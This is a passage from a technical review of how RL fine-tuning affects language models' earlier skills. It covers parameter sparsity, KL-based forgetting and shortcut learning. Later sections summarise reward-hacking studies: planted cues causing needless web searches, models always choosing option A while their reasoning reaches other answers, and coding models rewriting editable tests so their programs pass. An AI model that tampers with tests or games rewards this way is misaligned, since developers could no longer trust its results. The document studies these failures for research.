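RL can leave most of a model's parameters almost unchanged, which might be expected to protect old skills. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after RL and found that 68.5% to 96% of the parameters had kept their values to within 0.00001. SFT left only 6–15% unchanged. Their definition of RL includes methods such as DPO that learn from fixed pairs of better and worse answers. The RL changes were spread over nearly all layers and had nearly full rank, meaning that they acted in almost as many independent directions as the parameter matrices allow.

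Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, updating only the parameters that had changed the first time. In the on-policy run, where the model learned from its own fresh answers, the restricted model scored 72.2% on a maths benchmark against 69.8% for the original, and every parameter of the two models agreed to within 0.0001. This tolerance is loose because, at the learning rate they used, a parameter would need roughly 200 steps in one direction to move that far. Many parameters of the model from before RL might therefore have matched just as closely. The benchmark scores are better evidence that the frozen parameters mattered little. The researchers suggest that sparse updates may be why RL preserves earlier abilities better than SFT.

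The replies mostly concern rounding. Developers usually run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of parameters receive a non-zero gradient at each RL step, but about 99% keep the same bfloat16 value. A parameter has to move by roughly 1/256 of its size for the stored value to change. For a parameter of 0.02, that is about 0.00008, while a typical step is about 0.000003. The training program keeps a more precise copy in which small steps add up, so some of these changes eventually appear in the bfloat16 values. This fits the finding in *Sparsity Curse* (2026) that the share of unchanged parameters falls as RL continues.

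When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in a 32-bit format instead, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted the changes with a test designed for bfloat16 and found that RL had left 36–92% of parameters unchanged and SFT 0.6–18.8%. They don't think rounding fully explains this difference, because the more precise copy of the parameters would let steady small changes accumulate. They propose that the pretrained model's own structure steers RL towards particular parameters. Five RL runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, changed overlapping sets of parameters. In one layer, about 58% of the parameters that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with roughly 37–47% expected by chance. The updates also tended to lie away from the principal directions of each matrix, in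 which it acts most strongly.

None of these percentages measures spare capacity. An unchanged parameter may be essential to an old skill, and a small change to a shared parameter may disrupt that skill. In the image experiments in *RL's Razor*, three measures of the size of the parameter change accounted for only 34–58% of the variation in forgetting. If anything, the overlap between runs makes interference more plausible, since a shortcut and a genuine improvement may have to change many of the same parameters. This is an inference, because Zhu and colleagues did not compare runs that learned a shortcut with runs that genuinely improved on the same task.

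### How much capacity RL needs

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to each matrix, which is the product of two thin matrices. At rank 1, the smallest setting, the addition is a single column times a single row. Thinking Machines Lab trained an eight-billion-parameter model by RL on two maths datasets and found that rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as training every parameter, within the noise of the runs. The addition had about three million parameters, or 0.04% of the model. *Tina*, a project that used only LoRA for RL on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reports results competitive with other RL-trained versions of the same base model.

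The article attributes this to how little information RL supplies. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most about one bit per answer, regardless of the answer's length. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each therefore provides at most about 320,000 bits, while three million parameters at two bits each could store six million. Each update is the advantage multiplied by a gradient that depends on the sampled text. Given the model and its training history, the text provides no new information about which answers the reward favours, so any such information in the update comes from the advantage.

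Mukherjee and colleagues found updates of nearly full rank, which is compatible with rank 1 being enough if a few directions produce most of the improvement and sampling noise adds small changes in all the others.

Zhu and colleagues found no obvious gain in RL from PiSSA, a LoRA variant that works well for SFT. PiSSA places the trainable addition in the principal directions, and forcing updates into those directions often destabilized RL training. The location of the trainable parameters therefore matters as well as their number.

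This weakens the capacity account. If 320,000 bits are enough to teach a shortcut, an eight-billion-parameter model should have room for it, and RL could not convey a much more complex one in the same number of episodes. But the calculation only limits what training can learn about the reward, not the side effects. A rank-1 LoRA update acts on every prompt, with or without the cue, so it can still interfere with the skill. It leaves the original parameters unchanged, so removing it restores the original model. If a shortcut trained with LoRA damaged the skill, that would therefore show that such damage does not require overwriting.

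### RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues searched for a quantity that predicts forgetting. They compared SFT with RL on four tasks, training a three-billion-parameter language model separately on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a seven-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For the language model, they used GRPO as the RL method, with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They measured the language model's forgetting by the fall in its average score on six unrelated benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and coding. For the robot model, they measured how much worse it became at opening and closing drawers.

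Light training teaches a model little but also makes it forget little, so researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. RL improved performance on the new task with almost no change on the old ones. SFT reached similar scores only by losing older abilities, most sharply in maths.

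To find out why, they built a miniature version with a small network that had learned two things: to label images of clothing, and to give a digit with the right parity, odd or even, for an image of a digit. They then trained it further on parity alone. Any even digit counts as correct for an image of a 4, so many different ways of answering are perfect. Across hundreds of runs, one quantity predicted how much the network forgot about clothing. This was the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task:

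KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) ln(π₀(y) / π(y))

Here π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the original and trained models assign to answer y, and the result is averaged over the prompts. A curve fitted to this average accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had produced the model. For the language models, the figure was 71%.

Researchers also worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its original outputs, then used those labels for SFT. The network forgot less than it did with RL. RL therefore has no special protection against forgetting, and its advantage comes from the solution it reaches. A further comparison, on a chemistry task, separately varied whether the model trained on its own answers or outside ones and whether wrong answers were penalized. Training on its own answers (on-policy) caused little forgetting with or without penalties, while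 training on outside answers caused more in both cases.

The theoretical argument starts from a model that answers correctly with total probability P. If we discard its wrong answers and scale up the rest, we get

q(y) = π(y) / P for every correct answer y

q is the closest distribution to the model among those that always give correct answers, at a distance KL(q‖π) = −ln P. When the reward is 1 or 0, a policy-gradient step moves the model towards q. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating such steps leads to the fully rewarded policy nearest the starting point, if the policies that the model can represent form a suitably simple family. They acknowledge that neural networks generally don't meet this condition. SFT, by contrast, moves the model towards the answers in the dataset, however far they are from the model.

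The theorem is about minimizing KL(π‖π₀), but the best predictor of forgetting in the experiments was KL(π₀‖π), which can differ because KL divergence is not symmetric. At a perfect optimum KL(π₀‖π) would be infinite, because the trained model would never give some of the wrong answers that the original gave. In the miniature experiment the two divergences predicted forgetting about equally well (93% and 96%), so the difference may matter little for real runs that stop short of that optimum.

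The result also does not favour either limited capacity or interference as the explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues say they lack a mechanism for why larger shifts from the original model do more damage, and name both as candidates.

### Later challenges

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that RL forgets less than SFT, on models with up to eight billion parameters, and likewise attribute this to on-policy data. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their comparisons. But they built a simplified case where RL does worse. They represented the old and new tasks as two bell curves and trained a distribution to cover the new one. When that distribution was a single bell curve, the objective corresponding to RL lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old task, against 0.64 for the SFT objective. When it had two bell curves, one for each task, the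 SFT objective lost 0.12 and the RL objective left the old task's curve largely intact. They argue that real language models are more like the two-curve case.

This also depends on the training target. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a similar two-part model and finds that the RL-style objective preserves old behaviour when its target explicitly includes that behaviour. SFT on new examples alone drives the old part's share to zero, but adding old examples to the data prevents this. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) concludes more generally that such comparisons reflect the targets as well as the training methods. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT caused much less forgetting when the model resembled the teacher that wrote its training examples, and one SFT model beat the RL models on a hard science benchmark outside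 the training data.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) challenges the link between KL divergence and forgetting. In its experiments, the RL model kept more of its earlier skill, and more of the internal circuit behind it, than the SFT model did, even though its outputs had a higher KL divergence from the original model's. KL may therefore be a useful predictor of forgetting across many runs without causing it.

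### Whether the argument covers shortcuts

None of the experiments in *RL's Razor* contained a shortcut, so the following is an inference from its theorem, which treats all rewarded answers alike, including those produced by a shortcut. Suppose a model already uses a shortcut in half of its answers and solves 30% of the problems it attempts without it, so that 15% of its answers are honest successes. Moving to the shortcut alone requires a KL of −ln 0.5 = 0.69, while moving to honest successes alone requires −ln 0.15 = 1.90. The fully rewarded policy closest to the original keeps both kinds of answer in their original ratio, with 77% shortcuts, and requires a KL of only 0.43. RL could therefore favour a shortcut that is close to the original policy, and learning it could cause little forgetting.

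A rare shortcut, by contrast, is farther from the original model than honest success is. If the original model follows the cue in only 5% of its answers, a policy that uses only the shortcut has a KL divergence of 3.00 from it, compared with 1.26 for a policy that succeeds only honestly. If forgetting increases with KL divergence, we should expect an RL run that still ends up using the shortcut almost exclusively to forget more.

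Shenfeld and colleagues fitted their relation to KL on the new task and forgetting on unrelated tasks, not to whether a model that has learned a shortcut can still solve the same problems without the cue. If a model learned only to respond to the cue, its KL would be large on cued prompts, but its accuracy on uncued prompts would not fall. KL also doesn't identify shortcuts, since it can rise similarly whether or not a model hacks its reward. Measuring KL on uncued prompts would be more informative, because any shift there is a side effect of the shortcut training, though the model could still change its wording without losing accuracy.

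### Experiments that would separate the accounts

Each prediction below isolates one mechanism, although more than one could operate in the same run. All the experiments train a model on cued prompts and test it without the cue. The results should be compared with both the original model and a clean-RL control. Shortcuts should again be compared at equal levels of use, because a more complex shortcut may take longer to learn.

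| Experiment | Starvation | Capacity competition | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the same shortcut into larger models of one family | No fall at any size; missed improvement depends on how early the shortcut takes over | The fall shrinks and eventually disappears | No fixed trend with size; the fall follows the inner product of the gradients |
| Replace a one-line rule with a long list of memorized answers | No fall; similar missed improvement at equal shortcut use | The fall grows with the length of the list | The fall depends on which parameters the two behaviours share, not on length alone |
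| Mix in uncued prompts and reward correct answers | Improvement resumes | The skill or the shortcut stays below its full level, whatever the mix | With enough uncued prompts, the fall stops or reverses and the shortcut can remain |
| Remove from each update the part that would lower uncued success | The skill stays near its starting level, as before | The model cannot learn the full shortcut | The fall largely disappears and the model still learns the shortcut |
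| Freeze the original parameters and train a LoRA addition | No fall; improvement is still missed | Little or no fall if the shortcut fits in the addition | A fall is still possible while the addition is switched on |
| Track the inner product of each cued update with the uncued gradient | Near zero or positive, and shrinking as the shortcut takes over | Increasingly negative as the model runs out of room, even with balanced training | Negative during the steps in which the skill gets worse |

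## Experiments that plant an irrelevant cue in the training data

Testing these accounts requires a training run in which researchers know exactly what the shortcut is. The simplest way to ensure this is to plant one, by adding a feature that correlates with reward throughout training and then removing or moving it at test time. This design became well known through experiments on video games, where the agent had no earlier skill to lose. More recent experiments apply it to language models that could already do the task.

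### CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network agent to play it by RL, with a reward of 10 only for reaching the coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

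They call this *goal misgeneralization*: the agent acts competently in the new situation but pursues something other than what the reward was for. In a *capability failure*, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck. Both failures earn no reward, so the researchers counted them separately instead of relying on the score. Under their formal definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low and the agent's moves are better explained by pursuit of some goal than by a fixed rule without any goal.

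The agent might have learned to go to the wall at the end of the level, or just to move right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, so "move right" fits better. But the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, which suggests that the coin had a small influence. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it.

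The CoinRun agent trained from scratch for 200 million steps. It learned the shortcut while learning to run and jump, and had no earlier habit of seeking out coins. The experiment therefore shows that a shortcut can coexist with general competence, but not how a shortcut affects an existing skill.

It also leaves open whether the agent could have pursued the coin at all. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) include this capability in their definition. They provisionally count a model as capable of a task if tuning it to do the task is quick compared with training a model from scratch, which is close to the relearning test for erasure. If the CoinRun agent needed as much training as a new one to learn to chase coins, its behaviour would count as a capability failure under their definition.

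An obvious remedy is to train on levels where the coin is elsewhere, but this requires developers to have such levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a way to find and emphasize them, though it still assumes that some are available for training and that the reward is reliable on them.

### A cue for using the wrong tool

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted cues in the training data of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter language model from Alibaba. The model could search the web or run Python code while answering. The training set contained 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 maths problems, for which Python is useful. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1, whichever tools the model had used. Training ran for 30 GRPO steps of 64 questions each, so the model saw each question about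 twice.

In each run, the researchers attached one cue to every question of one kind. Three of the cues suggested searching: a label resembling a web index entry, a tag with the word "reference", and an instruction to put the final answer inside answer tags, which is common in systems that retrieve documents. The other three suggested programming: a notebook cell header, the opening line of a Python script, and a tag with the word "code".

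These cues indicate which tool will help but, unlike a leaked answer, don't reveal the solution. The shortcut therefore replaces only the choice of tool, and the model still has to do the rest of the work. If a search cue appears in a maths problem, a model that follows it will search needlessly. The model may ignore the results and still answer correctly, in which case a reward for the final answer doesn't discourage the search.

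The researchers gave the trained models each test question with and without the cue. Models that had seen search cues on factual questions in training also searched more on maths problems when the cue was present. With the web-index label, the search rate rose from 0.9% to 40.1% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 2.7% to 22.6% on problems from DeepMath, the harder collection used in training. The answer-tag instruction raised the rate by 9.5 percentage points on GSM8K and 21.7 on DeepMath, and the reference tag raised it by 20.1 and 7.7. In the clean-RL control, adding any of these cues at test time changed the search rate by less than two points.

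When the cue was absent, the models searched the web on at most 2.7% of maths problems. Training had therefore added the shortcut without removing their existing ability to skip unnecessary searches on these problems.

### What happened to the maths

Yang and colleagues use their accuracy figures mainly to show that their remedy, described below, does no harm. Because they also tested the untrained model and the clean-RL control, we can also use the figures to check whether the shortcut affected the model's ability to do maths. The interpretation below is ours. Each cell gives accuracy with the cue, then without it.

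| Cue in training | Test | Untrained model | Clean-RL control | Model trained with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tags | GSM8K | 89.0% / 90.0% | 89.2% / 89.2% | 81.6% / 93.4% |
| Answer tags | DeepMath | 54.6% / 58.2% | 51.2% / 56.4% | 48.8% / 57.4% |
| Web index | GSM8K | 86.6% / 90.0% | 86.8% / 89.2% | 83.0% / 84.4% |
| Web index | DeepMath | 58.4% / 58.2% | 59.0% / 56.4% | 53.4% / 54.0% |
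| Reference tag | GSM8K | 90.8% / 90.0% | 89.2% / 90.0% | 86.4% / 89.2% |
| Reference tag | DeepMath | 55.8% / 55.0% | 57.4% / 56.6% | 56.4% / 57.8% |

The answer-tag model's results are consistent with a parallel shortcut. It solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems without the cue, slightly more than the untrained model, but only 81.6% with it. The web-index model seems to have lost existing skill. Without the cue it solved 84.4%, which is 5.6 points below the untrained model and 4.8 below the clean-RL control, and it also did worse than both on DeepMath. The reference-tag model shows no clear loss without the cue.

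The web-index loss of 5.6 points on GSM8K may not be real, however. Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 0.2 points, which suggests that each test had 500 problems. At that size, the standard error of a difference between two GSM8K scores is about two points, so the choice of problems alone would not usually produce a loss this large. But this is the largest loss among six comparisons. The calculation also ignores differences between training runs, which Yang and colleagues could not measure because they trained only one model per condition.

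Three other runs offer a rough comparison. They attached the programming cues to the factual questions, and hardly any shortcut appeared. Without the cue, these models scored 91.0–92.4% on GSM8K and 59.4–63.2% on DeepMath. Across all six runs with cues on factual questions, accuracy averaged 90.4% on GSM8K and 59.1% on DeepMath, about the same as or slightly better than the untrained model's. The web-index run scored lowest of the six on both tests, either because its cue did damage that the others did not or by chance.

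Some repeated measurements also disagree. The untrained model's score on DeepMath without a cue is 58.2% in two places and 55.0% in another. On a set of factual questions called 2Wiki, the clean-RL control scores 51.2% without a cue in two comparisons and 34.8% in a third, although the condition appears to be the same. Differences of a few points are therefore weak evidence.

If the loss is real, the lack of a KL penalty doesn't explain it by itself. Yang and colleagues also turned the penalty off for the clean-RL control, whose GSM8K score without the cue was only 0.8 points lower than the untrained model's.

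Needless searches also don't explain all of the accuracy lost when the cue is present. With the web-index cue, the model searched on about 40% of GSM8K problems but was only 1.4 points less accurate than without it, so most of these searches can't have caused a wrong answer. The answer-tag instruction lowered accuracy by 11.8 points but raised the search rate by only 9.5 points. Even if every extra search had caused a wrong answer, 2.3 points of the drop would need another explanation. For example, the model might have written out less of its reasoning when it saw the instruction.

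The maths tests can't show much about whether a shortcut prevents improvement, because the clean-RL control didn't improve at maths. The factual questions would be a better test, since clean training raised accuracy on them from about 25% to 55%. A model that had learned to search when it saw the label might fail to search on a factual question without one. Yang and colleagues don't report this test, and they tested factual questions only on models trained with the cue on maths problems.

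### How reliable the cue has to be

In the runs above, the answer-tag instruction appeared only with factual questions. Yang and colleagues then weakened this connection by adding it to some maths problems. At 50%, the instruction does not help predict the kind of question.

| Share of cued training questions that were factual | Extra searches on DeepMath (points) | Extra searches on GSM8K (points) | DeepMath accuracy without the cue | GSM8K accuracy without the cue |
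|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 | 57.4% | 93.4% |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 | 57.2% | 91.2% |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 | 58.0% | 89.6% |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.4% | 94.2% |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 | 61.2% | 94.6% |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 | 57.8% | 91.0% |

The shortcut almost disappeared between 80% and 70%, even though at 70% a cued question was still more than twice as likely to be factual as mathematical. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a threshold but leave open whether it holds for other cues and longer training. Each row is a single run, so the threshold's exact location is uncertain.

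Exceptions to the cue seem to have been less effective here than in CoinRun, where exceptions in 2% of levels made a large difference. With 20% exceptions, the model still made over half as many extra searches on DeepMath as it did with none, and nearly as many on GSM8K as with none. One likely reason is that the language model had only 30 training steps to learn from the exceptions. It also often gets the full reward even when it searches needlessly, whereas a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin gets nothing.

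The last two columns show no evidence that a more reliable cue destroys the skill. Without the cue, the three models with a clear shortcut averaged 57.5% on DeepMath and 91.4% on GSM8K, close to the untrained model's 58.2% and 90.0%. The three models without a clear shortcut averaged 60.1% and 93.3%. These gaps of about two points are too small to establish either a missed improvement or a loss of skill. If they held up in repeated runs, they would indicate that the models with a shortcut improved slightly less, not that they lost skill.

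### Rewarding necessary tool calls

Yang and colleagues also tried to prevent the shortcut by changing the reward. During training, another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each tool call was necessary to answer the question, and each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5. After this training, none of the three search cues raised the search rate on maths problems by more than 0.3 points. Accuracy on GSM8K with the cue was 91.8–92.8%, compared with 81.6–86.4% for models trained on the answer reward alone.

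The penalty was in place from the start of training, so the result shows that it can prevent a shortcut but doesn't show whether it can repair a model that has already learned one. The penalty may have taught the model to judge when a search is needed, or made it reluctant to search in general. Search rates on factual questions would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports search rates only for maths.

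### Do shortcuts need a well-learned skill?

The programming cues had much less effect. When Yang and colleagues attached them to the maths problems, the cues did not clearly lead the model to run Python on factual questions. Adding the cue changed the rate of Python use by between −0.3 and +5.2 points, but the rate also changed by as much as 5.3 points in the clean-RL control.

To explain this, they propose that the model associates a cue with a tool only if it has learned to use that tool reliably. Accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on maths problems stayed between 45% and 50%.

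They then swapped the cues, putting the programming cues on factual questions and the search cues on maths problems. Neither arrangement produced much of a shortcut. On maths problems, the programming cues increased searching by at most 3.5 points. The model therefore apparently learns a strong shortcut only if the cue suggests the tool, even when it learns the task well. Before fine-tuning, the model almost never searched when a maths problem contained a search cue, so training must have turned a loose association in meaning between the cue and the tool into a habit of using the tool.

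The evidence that learning is necessary is weaker, because it comes from one task that the model learned and one that it didn't. The tasks also differ in which tools they use and how much those tools help. "Competence" may be the wrong word for the difference, since the model started with about the same accuracy on both kinds of question but improved with training only on the factual ones. GRPO strengthens whatever successful answers contain, so if Python calls don't make success more likely, it reinforces little that the cue could become associated with. One could test this by first training the model until Python clearly improves its maths, then adding the cue.

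### When the correct option is always A

A model's initial competence may have the opposite effect when the shortcut replaces the skill instead of triggering it in the wrong place. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions with four options. The correct option was always A in one version of the training set and randomly placed in the other, which served as the clean-RL control. They trained ten models from three families with GRPO, usually with three random seeds per condition, and tested them on 135 new questions with shuffled options.

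The smaller models often learned to choose A. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it 99% of the time and scored 26%, about the same as always choosing A. Its control scored 67%. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. The two-strategy model in the theory of gradient starvation predicts this, because a model that nearly always solves the problem has little to gain from a shortcut. Llama 3.1 8B is an exception, scoring 82% after clean training but only 31% after training with the answer at A.

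The order of training may help explain this. In the first stage, the models had to answer with a letter without reasoning first, and they reasoned before answering only in the last stage. A model that can solve a problem by working through it may do much worse when it has to answer immediately, so the shortcut had an early advantage over solving the problems. This explanation is an inference from the design, and training that allowed reasoning from the start would test it.

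The models' written reasoning often reached the correct answer even where accuracy was only 26%. Mishra and colleagues counted cases of *decoupling*, where the reasoning reaches the correct answer but the model selects a wrong option. According to a language model judge, this happened on 66% of questions for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 6% for its control. A model that always chose A would get about 75% of shuffled questions wrong, so most of this model's errors apparently followed sound reasoning. The model could still do the maths but did not use the result in its final choice, so the skill was suppressed rather than erased.

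The measured size of this effect depends heavily on the method. A simpler check, which tests whether the last number in the reasoning is the correct answer, found decoupling on only 19% of questions for the same model. The judge may accept reasoning that never quite reaches the answer, while the check misses reasoning that reaches it and then mentions another number.

Decoupling also doesn't explain the whole drop for every model. The questions a model got right, plus those where only its choice was wrong, give an upper limit on how often its reasoning succeeded. By the judge's count, this limit is 69% for the biased Qwen2.5-1.5B and 78% for its control. For Llama 3.1 8B, it is 60% for the biased model and 84% for the control. The biased Llama model's reasoning therefore probably got worse too, although it might just have written less of it out. We would need scores from before RL to separate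 lost skill from improvement that only the control made.

Shuffling the options leaves the cue in place, because every multiple-choice question has an option A. After shuffling, that option is wrong three times out of four. Asking the same problems without options would test the models with the cue removed. Unrelated multiple-choice questions also have an option A, which may explain why the habit of choosing it spread to them. On 50 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the biased Qwen2.5-1.5B models chose A 72–80% of the time, compared with 24–32% for the controls.

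Mishra and colleagues then trained the biased models for 200 more steps with shuffled answer options. The judged rate of decoupling fell to under 1% in Qwen2.5-3B, which is consistent with the skill having been suppressed, but was still 25% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B models also still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions.

### Irrelevant features that earn nothing

RL can also make a model less sensitive to irrelevant features. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems with GRPO and tested it at several points during training. They used MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, along with a version in which each problem contained one or two useless facts, such as "given that a = 7 and b = −5". Their measure of reliance on irrelevant features is the share of the original accuracy that the model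 loses when these facts are present:

Δ = (accuracy on the original problems − accuracy with the useless facts) / accuracy on the original problems

The relative loss in accuracy fell from 39% before RL to about 17% after 2,000 steps. This measure falls somewhat whenever general accuracy rises, because a loss of 15 points is 30% of an accuracy of 50% but only 25% of an accuracy of 60%. That effect is too small to explain a fall this large.

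This result is consistent with the planted-cue experiments, because nothing in the training made the useless facts predict reward. An answer that used them would usually be wrong, so GRPO would make such answers less likely. In the search-cue experiment, by contrast, the web-index label reliably indicated when searching would increase the reward. Together, the results suggest that RL reduces a model's use of features that lower the reward and increases its use of features that correlate with reward, whether or not they are relevant to the task. This also fits the answer-tag runs at 50% and 60%, where the cue carried little or no information and almost no shortcut appeared.

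Fu and colleagues found less consistent results in a related test when they added a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is" followed by an incorrect number. On MATH-500, the suggestion initially reduced the model's accuracy by 13%, but it had no measured effect after 2,000 training steps. On six-digit addition, which was not in the training set, the reduction grew from 7% to 58% after 1,000 steps and was still 20% after 2,000. A model that ignores irrelevant features on one kind of problem may therefore still be affected by them on another.

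They also argue that models reason better as they rely less on irrelevant features, meaning that the answer depends on the written working and not on suggestions in the prompt. Across checkpoints from two training runs, the correlation between the change in reliance and the change in reasoning was −0.68 (p = 0.065). That p-value corresponds to eight data points, which would include the starting point of each run, where both changes are zero by definition. Checkpoints from the same run are also not independent of one another. The correlation is therefore weak evidence.

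RL can undo a bad habit from earlier training if the habit earns no reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), a model solved 13.8% of GSM8K problems within two attempts after SFT on solutions with corrupted reasoning, compared with 43.6% after SFT on sound solutions. GRPO then brought both models to about 60%, within half a point of each other, so the low SFT score was a poor guide to what the model could still learn. The reward worked against the fault here, whereas it supports the shortcut when a cue is planted.

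### Planted features in other training methods

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted features in the training data for SFT, DPO and KTO (which learns from answers labelled good or bad). They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and compared training sets in which 10% or 90% of the examples had the feature. Unlike GRPO, these methods learn from fixed examples rather than the model's own fresh answers, so the results bear only indirectly on RL.

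The effects varied widely between datasets and training methods. In one maths dataset, the good solutions contained a particular common word, such as "number", and the bad ones did not. Raising the share of such examples from 10% to 90% changed average accuracy by less than two percentage points for each method (for example, from 55.1% to 56.7% for SFT). In a dataset of questions about documents, the planted examples treated "no answer" as the right response. The same increase cut accuracy from 46.5% to 10.8% for SFT and from 30.7% to 20.0% for KTO, but only from 30.9% to 28.4% for DPO.

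The results may differ between the datasets because a model can follow some planted patterns and still do the task, but not others. It can include the word "number" in a solution and still solve the problem, but it can't reply "no answer" and also answer the question. The same distinction applies to the RL experiments. A model can make a needless search and still solve the problem, and most of the searches prompted by the web-index label did little harm. A model that always chooses A gets most shuffled questions wrong, though it can still reason correctly before choosing.

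Shuieh and colleagues do not report scores for the models before fine-tuning. Their comparison shows the effect of adding more planted examples, but not whether even the models trained with 10% planted examples lost some of their original skill.

A model's reliance on a planted cue can also depend on the instructions in its prompts. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes an SFT experiment in which reviews that mentioned a restaurant's ambiance always had a high sentiment score. When the test reversed this pattern, a Llama 3 8B model trained on these reviews was less accurate than one trained without the pattern. The researchers then repeated the training with a prompt that told the model to rely on ambiance, and left that instruction out of the test. The best such prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy, while prompts that named an unrelated feature, such as shoe size, did much worse.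 If the same holds for RL, developers who know about a cue but can't remove it might be able to confine the shortcut to prompts that ask for it.

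## Coding models that could alter their own tests

Researchers can remove a planted cue from the prompt and see whether the model behaves differently. In another group of experiments, the loophole is in the grader. A set of tests checks the programs a language model writes, but the researchers leave the tests editable, so the model can replace them with tests its program is certain to pass. After training, the researchers lock the tests and measure how many problems the model solves. Locking the tests closes the loophole but doesn't necessarily change anything the model can see, so a model that has learned to replace tests may keep trying to.

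### The same training with and without the loophole

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. An answer earned 0.5 if the code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. They trained each model twice, once with the tests locked and once with the ability to change them. Each run had 200 GRPO steps of 256 answers. The prompt contained the problem and the outline of the required function, but no mention that the model could change the tests.

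They then locked the tests and measured accuracy on new LeetCode problems and on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. Separately, they left the loophole open and measured how often each model used it.

| Model | Training | Uses the loophole when open | LeetCode | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Loophole open | 99.9% | 1.2% | 57.3% | 48.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Tests locked (clean RL) | 2.5% | 15.2% | 68.2% | 52.4% |
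| Llama-3.2-3B | Loophole open | 78.9% | 1.9% | 43.2% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Tests locked (clean RL) | 1.9% | 6.8% | 48.7% | 42.2% |

The loophole-trained models did worse on all three tests, but some of the gaps are small. Wu and Tang also ran clean training with four countermeasures against the shortcut. These should have little effect when the tests are locked, so the spread of those scores roughly indicates the noise. The five clean Llama runs scored between 40.0% and 48.8% on MBPP, a range that includes the loophole-trained model's 40.2%. That model scored below every clean Llama run on LeetCode and HumanEval, and the loophole-trained Phi-4-mini scored below every clean Phi-4-mini run on all three tests. But HumanEval has only 164 problems, so Phi-4-mini's 10.9-point deficit there amounts to about 18 problems.

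These results don't show how much skill the models lost, because neither the main tables nor the appendices include a score for the untrained models. Phi-4-mini's 14-point deficit on LeetCode is measured against clean RL, so it includes missed improvement as well as any lost skill. The lost skill would be 10.8 points if the untrained model solved 12% of the problems, but only 1.8 points if it solved 3%. Wu and Tang trained on problems that were hard for these models, so a low starting score is plausible but unconfirmed.

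### Attempts at the shortcut when the tests are locked

Even with a baseline score from the untrained model, 1.2% would be a poor measure of what Phi-4-mini could do. In training, replacing the tests earned full reward regardless of the rest of the program, so the model could stop writing careful solutions without losing reward. If it still does this when the tests are locked, it will fail problems it is able to solve.

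Wu and Tang print two answers from step 100 that show how a score can fall through carelessness or formatting, though these are hand-picked examples on different problems. Llama's program for counting the swaps needed to rearrange a string returns zero for every string with equal numbers of 0s and 1s. Phi-4-mini's solution to a geometry puzzle is a short, incorrect formula, and it leaves out the class that the same model had put around its function at step 5. If the locked tests call the function through that class, even a correct formula would fail.

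A simple calculation gives some idea of how much this could explain. Suppose a model attempts the shortcut in a share *h* of its answers whether or not the tests are locked, and solves nothing in those answers. Suppose also that in the remaining answers it succeeds as often as the clean-RL model, whose accuracy is *c*. Its accuracy with the tests locked is then

(1 − h) × c

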